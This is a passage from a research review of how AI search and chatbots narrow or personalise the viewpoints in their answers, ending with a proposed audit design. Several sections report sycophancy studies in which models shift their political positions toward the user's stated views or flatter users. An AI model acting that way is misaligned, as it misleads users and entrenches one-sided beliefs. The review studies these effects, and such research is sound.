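Each list had about nine pages, so an overlap of 0.18 means two lists shared roughly three. Chance explains only part of the difference. When the researchers ran 100 queries twice, the two runs overlapped by 0.78 for organic results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

Other audits also found that AI systems use different sources from ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains (websites) that AI Overviews drew on were outside Google's organic top 10, and 27% outside even the top 100. In the spring 2026 crawl by Xu and colleagues, nearly 30% of cited domains did not appear in the first-page results. The lower figure doesn't establish a trend, because the two teams used different queries. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared four AI systems with Google's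 top 10 and found that average domain overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

Traditional search engines also show low overlap with each other. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's organic results with Bing's, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. The two engines scored 0.14, lower than Google's score against either AI system. Two lists can differ this much without either being narrow.

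Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*, because all 21 had blocked the crawler setting that lets it use their pages. Google Search and AI Overviews each retrieved them for at least 20 queries. An argument that appeared only in those publications could not have reached Gemini through its search.

### Why ten websites may carry one view

Source overlap and source counts don't measure viewpoints. An answer about rent control might cite ten websites once each, among them estate agents, landlords' associations and financial newspapers. If all ten argue that rent control reduces the housing supply, the answer has an effective number of ten sources but only one viewpoint. Another answer that cites only an encyclopedia article explaining five positions may present all five.

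Comparisons between engines have the same problem. Two engines could share no sources and still produce the same argument, or use the same pages and produce opposite conclusions.

Researchers sometimes treat source diversity as a stand-in for viewpoint diversity. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of how models look for information, scores how many domains a model retrieves and how evenly it uses them. Higher scores count as better, on the reasoning that a broader range of sources exposes users to a broader range of perspectives. That may be true on average, but it needs to be tested separately. A study of journalists, *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), distinguishes source diversity from content diversity, following the media scholar Philip Napoli.

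Kirsten and colleagues came closer to measuring content. They used a language model to identify the main concepts in the results for each query, then calculated the share that each engine mentioned. Organic search covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the generative systems covered between 71% and 78%. GPT-4o with optional search scored lowest and averaged one link for every four answers. Gemini used about nine pages and scored only seven percentage points higher. The number of sources was therefore a poor indicator of the range of topics in the answer.

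Some differences don't show in the averages. On a given query, a generative system and organic search shared only 60% to 68% of concepts. Where the engines agreed least, often because the query was vague or ambiguous, median coverage was 67% for organic search and 55% for AI Overviews. The researchers used only the titles and snippets of organic results, so someone who opened the pages would find more.

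Concepts are still topics rather than viewpoints. Two articles can discuss "housing supply" and disagree about whether rent control reduces it. An answer could mention every concept and present only one view of each.

Kirsten and colleagues measured disagreement more directly, using questions that could be answered yes, no or neither. All ten organic results gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of queries, so a searcher would usually see some disagreement. Only 26% of generative answers were mixed, while 55% were yes and 19% were no. But many of the questions were factual, such as whether two Spanish regions share a border, and a single clear answer is better when some of the pages are wrong. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the writing step, because the AI systems may have used different pages.

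Grossman and colleagues found a similar pattern on debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots, where a plain yes or no is harder to defend. On these questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened by taking a side, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these overviews may have covered the other side further down, where fewer people would read it.

### The Reddit Answers audit

Reddit Answers searches the discussion site's posts and comments and writes one response from them. Because that material is public, researchers can compare what the system used with what it passed over. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, did this in four stages:

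1. They collected a year of posts from 20 communities that offer advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and parenting.
2. A language model turned the posts into short questions, 500 for each community and 10,000 in total.
3. They put every question to Reddit Answers three times, with about five hours between runs, and got 30,000 answers.
4. They downloaded the full discussions behind the answers, which came to 337,690 threads and 14.68 million comments.

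#### Retrieval

For questions from the ten larger communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts, and the median Jaccard overlap was 0.60. For the ten smaller communities, the figures were 24.6% and 0.43.

When two runs on a question from a larger community used the same posts, the two answers were almost identical 89.6% of the time. When the posts differed, this happened only once in 8,657 pairs. For smaller communities, the figures were 74.8% and 0.01%. Goyal and colleagues conclude that essentially all the variation between runs begins with retrieval. Reddit could also produce this pattern by sometimes reusing a stored answer, although the researchers say the system generates a new answer for each submission.

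Even when runs retrieved different posts, their answers were often similar. Across all pairs of runs, the median text similarity was 0.91 for the larger communities, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. Such scores are hard to interpret, as the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* showed. Retrieval changed the text, but the audit didn't test whether it changed the viewpoints.

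Retrieval also affected which communities were represented. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and fewer than one post in five came from the community that had supplied the question. For questions from the smaller communities, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. Someone whose question suits a New Zealand personal finance forum might therefore get an answer based mainly on posts from much bigger forums, where fewer people know the local rules.

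Popularity mattered at this stage too. Each question came from a real post, so the researchers knew of at least one relevant post the system should find. It found that post for 35.7% of questions from the larger communities and 42.6% from the smaller ones. When the post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was about 2.7 times as high, the odds of finding it were 24% higher in the larger communities and 16% higher in the smaller ones.

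#### Selection

Goyal and colleagues then compared comments within the same thread, so that differences in topic could not explain the results. They report odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the system was more likely to select a comment with that feature. The last column applies each ratio to a comment that would otherwise have a 10% chance of being selected.

| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | 10% chance becomes |
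|---|---|---|
| Score rank in the thread one standard deviation higher | 2.88 | 24% |
| Contains an external link | 2.25 | 20% |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 | 18% |
| Formality one standard deviation higher | 1.49 | 14% |
| First-person experience one standard deviation higher | 0.79 | 8% |
| Has Reddit's "controversial" flag | 0.74 | 8% |

The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Selected comments also came earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the system passes on an advantage that has little to do with their content.

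Comments that describe personal experience get fewer votes, but this explains only part of the result. After adjustment for score, position and age, the odds ratio for experience was still 0.86.

Unpopular comments, those with a score of zero or below, made up 5.1% of all comments in the threads but only 0.53% of the selected ones. This is the audit's strongest hint that minority viewpoints drop out. But Goyal and colleagues did not label the position each comment took, and people also downvote comments for being rude or wrong. Popular comments may also answer the question better. The main results held up in checks for hidden differences of this kind, though an observational study cannot rule them out.

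#### Writing and citation

The writing step removed most of the remaining first-person language. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments the system quoted, but 0.06% of the text in its answers. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions from web searches, the figures were 0.3% and 0.9%.

A summary has to describe other people's experiences in the third person, so it can use the word "I" less than its sources do without losing viewpoints. "I stopped taking it because it made me dizzy" might become "some people stop because of dizziness". This keeps the position and the reason, but a reader can no longer tell whether they came from one person or a hundred. If the answer says only "consider stopping if you feel dizzy", it has turned the experience into general advice.

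Reddit Answers quoted more than 97% of the comments it listed, so little was lost between listing and quoting. It may have read other comments without listing them, but outsiders could not see that.

General AI search does not replace this material. Only 18 of the two GPT models' 4,932 citations (0.4%) led to Reddit, while many more led to sites such as those of the UK's National Health Service and the US tax authority. Those sites may be more reliable on facts, but they won't describe what it is like to live with a diagnosis.

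### Selection and writing in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can keep the available documents fixed and change one step at a time. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the selection step. It used collections in which every passage already had a viewpoint label, and it set a fixed limit on how much text the model received.

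In one example, the question was how people's perceptions of corruption differ, and the available passages contained four viewpoints. A standard method that favours relevant passages with little repetition chose evidence for three of them. It left out the people who saw no corruption, although a passage with that view would have fitted.

Duan and colleagues trained a small ranking program to estimate how many new viewpoints each passage would add to those already chosen. Its selection covered all four viewpoints. Across four collections, the program raised viewpoint coverage by up to 0.047 over the best competing method. This modest gain applies to the passages the model receives, not to the answers it writes.

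Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, tested whether selecting better documents leads to better answers. They counted facts instead of viewpoints. Their method chose ten documents that contained 77% of the facts a complete answer should include. An ideal selector, which knew in advance where every fact was, reached 86%. But answers written from the ideal selection contained no more of these facts than answers written from their method's selection, so the extra facts were lost at the writing step.

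The share of essential facts that the answer fully supported rose by 0.086 after the model was asked twice to criticise its answer, name the documents it had underused and write again. Asking for a longer answer at the outset didn't help. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small, and a leading model might use its sources better.

Retrieval still matters, since *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that the range of facts in the retrieved documents predicts the range of facts in the answer better than the documents' relevance does. The two results are compatible if wider retrieval helps until the model can no longer use the additional material.

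### Pages read but not cited

An audit that relies on citations can miss much of what a model read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came with logs of the pages each model had visited.

| Median per answer | Relevant pages visited | Pages cited |
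|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o models | 2 | 2 |
| Google's Gemini models | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity's Sonar models | 10 | 5 |

Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. After adjusting for topic and length, the researchers estimated that a typical answer from Gemini or Sonar left about three relevant pages uncited.

GPT-4o's perfect record is probably misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the logs before releasing them. They note that 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its logs, so the logs were incomplete. A small gap between the pages a model visits and the pages it cites can therefore mean either that the model credits its sources well or that the company hasn't disclosed every visit.

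The gap does not measure viewpoint loss. The three uncited pages might repeat the cited ones, or they might contain the only objections to the answer's conclusion. They might also have influenced the answer. To find out, researchers would have to read them and label their viewpoints, which the study did not attempt. The models are also old, and their APIs may return different citations from the consumer products.

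An answer can cite a source and still misreport its view. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. If an answer credits a campaign group with an argument the group never made, the group will still count as represented in a tally of sources.

### Searching for the missing view

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, tested a system that deliberately looks for views its earlier answers left out. It changes both retrieval and writing:

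1. The system searches the web, writes an ordinary answer and summarises the viewpoints in it.
2. The model proposes a viewpoint that it has not yet covered.
3. It writes a new search query for that viewpoint and ranks the results by relevance and by how much they differ from earlier documents.
4. It writes an answer from the new viewpoint, then revises it to fit the original question.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has ten answers.

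The researchers tried this with four models on 200 questions, half of them on political and social issues. They split the ten answers to each question into claims and measured the share of claims that were distinct, which they call coverage diversity. A language model graded quality on a five-point scale. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on the political and social questions.

| Method | Coverage diversity | Quality |
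|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.43 | 4.92 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.40 | 4.75 |
| Retrieval with several techniques to diversify the documents | 0.45 | 4.79 |
| DIVERGE | 0.75 | 4.85 |

Diversifying the documents alone barely made the answers more diverse. Ordinary retrieval made them slightly more alike, although it had increased claim diversity when Wright and colleagues gave different prompts different passages. Across all the tests, DIVERGE roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model ten times without retrieval, while average quality fell by less than 2%. Quality fell by about 3% to 5% on the general questions and by at most 1.5% on the political and social ones, where one model's quality improved.

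Removing the search step lowered quality, which suggests that retrieval mainly supplied evidence for views the model had already generated. Ten answers to a question cost about 17.5 cents with this method, compared with 7.4 cents for ordinary retrieval, and both methods took about half an hour.

DIVERGE does not check its answers against a reference set. The model generates the viewpoints itself, so it may never search for one that it hasn't learned or would rate as implausible. The measured gain is also spread over ten answers, most of which take a single viewpoint. A reader who saw only one could get a narrower view than from an ordinary answer. To give readers the measured gain, a product would have to show several answers or merge them, and merging would add another writing step at which views could disappear.

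## Do generative answers narrow differently for different users?

Generative answers can narrow differently across users for at least three reasons. People word the same question differently, they sometimes state an opinion that the model's answer then supports, and some products store information about them. Only personalization based on stored information closely resembles Pariser's filter bubble, and it is the cause researchers have tested least.

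Suppose three people who dislike rent control use the same chatbot. Dana asks why rent control fails. Omar says it is unfair to landlords, then asks whether cities should have it. Lucy asks only whether cities should have it, but last month she told the chatbot that she lets out two flats. All three might get mostly arguments against rent control. Dana could fix this by rewording her question, Omar by keeping his opinion to himself, and Lucy by turning off the chatbot's memory. Someone who saw only the three answers couldn't tell these causes apart.

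### How people word their questions

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran an early experiment on wording with a 2023 version of GPT-4. It had 115 participants in the United States and four steps:

1. Participants gave their opinion on universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for sanctuary cities.
2. The researchers randomly gave each person a conventional search page, a chatbot, or a chatbot that linked to its sources. All three searched the same 47 documents on the topic, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.
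3. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.
4. They gave their opinion again and rated two new articles, one that agreed with their original view and one that opposed it.

The "excess" in the table is the share of queries or sentences that supported a person's original view minus the share that opposed it. The last two rows give the difference between the ratings of the like-minded article and the opposing one.

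| | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of confirming queries | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Excess of confirming sentences in essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Gap in agreement (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Gap in trust (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

People who used the chatbots asked more one-sided questions than people who used web search, but their attitudes and essays did not differ significantly. The gap in agreement was about twice as large after using either chatbot as after using web search, while the gap in trust was significantly larger only for the chatbot that linked to sources. Otherwise, the links made little difference, and participants clicked on fewer than one per session on average.

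Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation encourages people to write longer and more opinionated queries. One participant, for example, began a question about student debt by complaining about greedy colleges. But an excess of 15% is only about half a query per person, and people who used web search were also selective when choosing which articles to open. Of the articles they opened that took a side, about 58% agreed with them. Of the time chatbot users spent reading one-sided answers, about 60% went to answers that agreed with them. These figures are only roughly comparable, but counting queries alone seems to exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of search.

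In a second study, the researchers made the chatbot agree or disagree with the user by changing both its instructions and the documents it could search. The paper's introduction lists 213 participants, but its methods and results sections list 223.

| | Agreeing | Neutral | Disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of confirming queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
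| Excess of confirming sentences in essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Gap in agreement | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Gap in trust | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The agreeing chatbot greatly increased one-sided questioning and widened the gap in agreement. Its effect on attitudes, compared with the neutral chatbot, narrowly missed statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot made essays more balanced, though this difference was also of borderline significance, and it did not significantly reduce one-sided questioning. Participants noticed when the chatbot was biased against them but did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

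The first study had about 38 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects about a fifth that size on Facebook, so the lack of a measured change in attitudes in the first study is weak evidence that none occurred. The second study took its 75 neutral users from the first and recruited the others later, so its comparisons with the neutral group are less reliable than those from a fully randomised experiment.

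The closed set of documents could have hidden some of the effect of wording, because it was balanced, whereas a one-sided question on the open web may retrieve mostly one-sided pages. The conventional search page was also much cruder than Google, because it matched words by how they sound. Participants made 3.4 queries on average, barely above the required minimum of three, so many may have continued only because they had to. In everyday use, some would have stopped after one question.

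Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports a related result from a field experiment on a live events website. With a chat tool, people searched fewer of the site's three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) in a session and more often searched for things the site did not list. The site keeps no user profiles, so stored preferences cannot explain these changes. But someone who finds the right concert quickly has no reason to search other categories. Narrow searching is also much less worrying for entertainment than for health policy.

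### When the user states an opinion

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several kinds of sycophancy, including agreeing with false claims, approving of what a user did in a personal conflict and supporting a user's political views. The last matters most here, because Mundada and colleagues found that answers covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief.

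The largest test of current systems, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and randomly varied the user's politics. In the conversations about abortion, the simulated user first revealed a view through small talk, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without giving a view counted as a refusal.

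| System | Refusals | Range of average positions across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted towards each user's side. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek rarely took a position. When it did, its answers to strong conservatives were almost completely against abortion, while its answers to all other groups broadly favoured legal abortion.

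An average across all users would hide these differences. A system that tells liberals 8 and conservatives 2 has the same average as one that tells everybody 5.

Timoneda measured which positions the models took, not how many viewpoints their answers covered. He counted Gemma's first replies as refusals, but they set out both sides at length, so they may cover more viewpoints than a direct answer from GPT-5.5.

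All six systems agreed with each user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Claude's average answer was 4.5 out of 10 for people who disliked it and 8.2 for people who liked it. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user. Grok made the most concessions to climate sceptics. Timoneda concludes that the systems show restraint on politics as a matter of policy, since they can clearly adapt to users.

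A user's stated view on one subject can also affect answers on another. After a conversation about abortion, Grok's answers on gun control moved towards the user's presumed side, although the user had not mentioned guns. On abortion itself, Grok 3's answers moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3's moved only towards conservative users.

The scripts may exaggerate how often this happens, because few people explain their politics at such length and then demand a verdict three times. Claude and Grok rarely took a position, so their estimates are based on only 65 and 122 answers. Timoneda also ran a very strict test that counted every refusal as the answer least favourable to his finding. On abortion, only the result for GPT-5.5 passed.

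Users can reveal their politics through an opinion or through a label such as "conservative". *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the two. The study gave 13 models short news items about 450 policy dilemmas, and each prompt included an opinion, a description of the user's political type, both or neither. Some models responded more to opinions and others more to identity. When a prompt contained both, the model's answer generally shifted by less than the sum of the two separate effects. Telling a model to play a political character changed its starting position but had little effect on how far users could move it. The prompts asked for an opinion on the news, so answers to requests for information might shift less.

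Other research suggests that models adapt more to users on one political side than the other. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes a US study in which models moved strongly towards conservative users but only slightly towards progressive ones. In Timoneda's test, by contrast, GPT-5.5 moved by roughly similar amounts in both directions, from an average of 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing to 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives.

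Even an answer to an anonymous user may reflect the model's guess about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers asked models which survey answer an unidentified person would prefer, and the models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. Introducing the user as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree changed the models' own survey answers much less than a partisan cue did. A blank account is therefore a useful baseline, but the model may not treat its user as politically neutral.

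### What the product remembers

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether stored information about a user changes ChatGPT's answers, using GPT-4o. They gave it the views of a typical Republican or Democratic voter on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. Sometimes they typed these views into the custom instructions, a box for standing information, and sometimes they discussed them with ChatGPT until it saved them to memory. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored views.

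The stored views had the most effect on the priorities ChatGPT suggested. When asked how to improve America, it suggested border security and local school choice to the Republican with custom instructions, and clean energy and electoral reform to the Democrat, although the stored views had not mentioned immigration or energy. The researchers found no link between politics and the news stories ChatGPT selected, and little difference in its choice of scientific developments or its account of the effects of climate change.

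Chance could explain some of the differences. The researchers asked most questions only once per version, so they could hardly tell how much the answers would have varied anyway. The two Republican versions had an average word overlap of 0.23, about the same as a Republican and a Democratic version with the same kind of stored information (0.24). Word overlap is a crude measure, and the researchers' close reading did find political patterns, but three accounts are too few to show how common such patterns are.

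The memory feature also stored some views more easily than others. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated the statements ten times, but discussing the statements got it to save views on some topics. After 20 messages against diversity programmes, it had still not saved that view, and the researchers had to tell it explicitly to remember. Two users who express their politics equally often could therefore end up with different profiles.

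None of these experiments shows whether a stored political profile changes the sources an AI search engine retrieves. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared several systems on about 11,000 queries and likewise found large differences in sources, but it searched from one location and did not vary the user. If people choose products whose politics they like, that would produce selective exposure even without a stored profile.

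### Effects on what readers believe

An answer can change opinions without being personalised. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Summaries of benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations in their direction, and summaries of harms by 0.27. Summaries of harms also changed people's intentions (0.21) and support for policies (0.23), but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

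Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits were more persuasive to people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so a balanced overview would probably have smaller effects.

In another experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the separate effects of one-sided content and flattery in answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant effect. People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to biased content, the opposite of what Xu, Dash and colleagues found for summaries of benefits, so trust alone does not reliably predict who is most at risk.

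Agreeable answers can also make people more certain without changing their position. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied this by asking people to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing sequence" but someone guesses "even numbers". If the AI offers only increasing sequences of even numbers, every example seems to confirm the guess. The person could reason correctly and still become more confident in the wrong rule. Participants who used GPT with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident over the task, or 0.24 standard deviations. The task was not political, but selective evidence could have the same effect in a political discussion.

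AI summaries may also change readers' impressions of what other people think. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussion threads. Participants conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed than when they read the comments alone. Written summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less. A summary can therefore exaggerate either the pressure to agree or the balance of opinion, depending on its format.

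### Dividing users or flattening views

Personalised answers could leave people with little common ground. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that they will create narrower echo chambers than social media did, but he does not measure this. Personalised feeds have had mostly weak effects, which is a reason to be cautious about his prediction. But a model can adapt an answer's reasoning and wording as well as the choice of articles, so personalised answers may have stronger effects than feeds.

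Giving all users the same answer has the opposite drawback, because it can make what they write more alike. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. The summaries also reduced participation and made the comments more similar to the summaries themselves. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Some of those writers may have learned to see both sides, while others may have stopped expressing a view they still held.

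*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries were less partisan and less emotional than the articles, and the articles supported about 83% of the summaries' sentences. Such summaries might help readers of a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper understand each other better, but they might also leave out what makes each newspaper's argument distinctive. Measures of partisanship can't distinguish between these outcomes.

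Neutrally worded questions can also produce answers that are slanted the same way for all users. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI summaries of history subtly shifted readers' opinions even when the questions were neutral and the facts correct. Writing tools may have a similar effect. *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that language models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when researchers told them to preserve the meaning.

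A shared tool can broaden a debate if its designers intend it to, so giving everyone the same assistance does not inevitably narrow the range of views. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports experiments, the second with 2,611 participants, in which a bot added missing arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare. The bot widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI.

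The content of the answer everyone gets probably matters more than personalisation for someone who asks a single question and reveals nothing, but personalisation could easily matter more for someone who discusses politics with the same assistant for months. Both problems are hard to notice within one conversation, because the reader doesn't see the answers other people got or the viewpoints that everyone's answer left out.

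### The case for bounded personalisation

Gârbacea proposes adapting the style, tone, length, language and technical level of answers to each user's preferences, while keeping facts and safety information the same for everyone. Adapting answers on value-laden subjects would require transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing biased views. Users could inspect, correct or delete what the system had learned about them.

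A novice and an economist need different explanations of rent control, and a single answer may serve both badly. Gârbacea also argues that the usual alternative, training for an average user, favours the preferences of English-speaking, Western and educated people. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that a single standard for all uses would be a mistake, because suitable behaviour depends on the community and setting.

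One objection is that personalisation makes systems harder to hold to account. If everybody gets a different answer, an auditor can't judge the product from a few examples. Detailed profiles could also help a company or political group find the arguments most likely to manipulate each person. Gârbacea replies that universal limits, independent audits and user control can contain these risks, and that imposing majority preferences on everyone is itself a form of manipulation. Her paper argues for the limits but does not test them, so it is unclear whether they would work.

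She suggests that a system could satisfy users as far as possible while meeting a minimum standard of diversity. In terms of viewpoint coverage, this could mean choosing the answer *a* that best satisfies user *u*, but only from answers that cover at least a share *c* of the reference set:

$$\max_a \; \text{Satisfaction}_u(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Coverage}(a) \geq c$$

A lopsided answer can easily meet this limit. Suppose a 200-word text on rent control gives 140 words to the user's view and 20 words to each of three others. Its coverage is 4 out of 4, but its effective number of viewpoints is only 2.6. Gârbacea counts emphasis among the features a system may adapt, yet emphasis determines how much exposure each viewpoint gets.

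A stricter version would also set a minimum share of the text for each viewpoint and would not order the viewpoints according to the user's politics. The system could still explain every argument at the reader's level and in their language. Some users would like such answers less, which is both a commercial and a technical problem, because the human ratings companies use to train models tend to reward agreement.

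## How should an audit of generative answers be designed?

A good audit puts many real questions to the product people use, scores the answers against a list of viewpoints fixed beforehand, and has people check the scores. Each of these choices can change the result. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that definitions and measures had the same effect in echo chamber studies. An audit team should therefore make and publish its choices before collecting any answers.

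### The procedure

1. State the construct. Nobody can test the claim that "AI answers are narrow". A team can test what share of the reference set the first answer explains to an adult in Ireland with a new account and web search switched on. It should also decide whether the main score describes a single answer or many answers combined.
2. Sample real questions. Researchers tend to write tidy debate questions, while a tenant might type "why is my rent going up again". Forum posts, donated chats and surveys about what people last looked up are better sources than trending searches, which lean towards sport. Independent readers can then pick out the questions that have a real dispute behind them.
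3. Fix the reference set. A survey with expert additions is a reasonable start, and the team should store a dated copy before the first answer arrives. If an answer later contains a sound viewpoint that is missing from the list, the team can add it, but it must then rescore every product.
4. Choose baselines. A results page shows what the answer may have replaced, and the team should score the top three links as well as the top ten because few people read further. An encyclopedia article shows how much one text can cover, provided the comparison allows for its length. Earlier versions of the same product show whether it is improving, but only if somebody saved their answers before the company withdrew them.
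5. Repeat the runs, then vary the wording and the user profile one at a time. The repeats come from identical blank accounts, and they matter because even an unchanged question can get a new text, as happened with Reddit Answers. Three wordings (neutral and leaning each way) and three profiles (blank, left-wing and right-wing) give nine combinations.
6. Score the answers with a language model and have people score a random subset without knowing which product wrote which answer. A refusal gives the reader no viewpoints, so it should count as zero coverage, with the refusal rate reported separately.
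7. Report the spread as well as the mean. If one product covers half the viewpoints every time and another alternates between all and none, both average 0.5. The report should give the variation between questions, runs and user profiles, the share of answers with only one viewpoint, and the viewpoints that were missing most often.

The fifth step needs a rule for telling a real effect from chance. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, used one that is easy to adapt. They compared how often answers differed between two conditions with how often they differed between repeated runs of the same condition. If a left-wing and a right-wing account receive different answers no more often than two blank accounts do, the audit has found no sign of personalisation.

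### Three ways to collect answers

| Method | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Cheap, fast and easy to repeat | The product's hidden instructions, filters, memory and layout |
| Automated test accounts | The product as a new user sees it | The histories of real users |
| Data donated by users | Real questions and real histories | People who don't volunteer, and a common set of questions |

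An API lets software send questions directly to a model. Most researchers use one because collecting answers from a chat website is slow, but the website's answers can differ from the API's and draw on different sources.

In *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026) asked GPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 44 organisations that build on blockchains. Through their APIs, all three cited nothing from the social network X, even when the researchers explicitly requested it. On Perplexity's ordinary website, 12.13% of the sources came from X. An auditor with only the API would have concluded that Perplexity never uses posts from X. The website figure comes from one question per organisation on a subject that people discuss heavily on X, so the gap between the API and the website could be much smaller for questions about housing or abortion.

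The API can also make one product look narrower than it is and another look broader. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, a 2026 audit of product recommendations, sorted each answer's sources into types, such as manufacturers, review sites and online communities.

| Answers that used only one type of source | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini | 32.5% | 4.2% |

No single correction could fix both errors. The website and the API also used different model settings, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the access method. The size of the difference matters more than its cause to an auditor who wants to know what users see.

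In the broadest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the APIs and the chatbot websites. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs on average, and repeated runs agreed 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding leaked or published system prompts (the instructions a product gives its model) and changing the API's settings didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers could match each website only to the closest documented API model, so some of the difference may come from slightly different models.

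Turning on web search can affect results more than the choice between website and API. When Encarnación and colleagues tested ChatGPT, accuracy differed by two or three points between the website and the API, but turning on search lowered it by up to eight. The website and the API often cited different pages even when they chose the same answer. The website also had a side panel listing extra sources that the API did not return, so an auditor has to decide whether to count readers as exposed to a source they must click to see.

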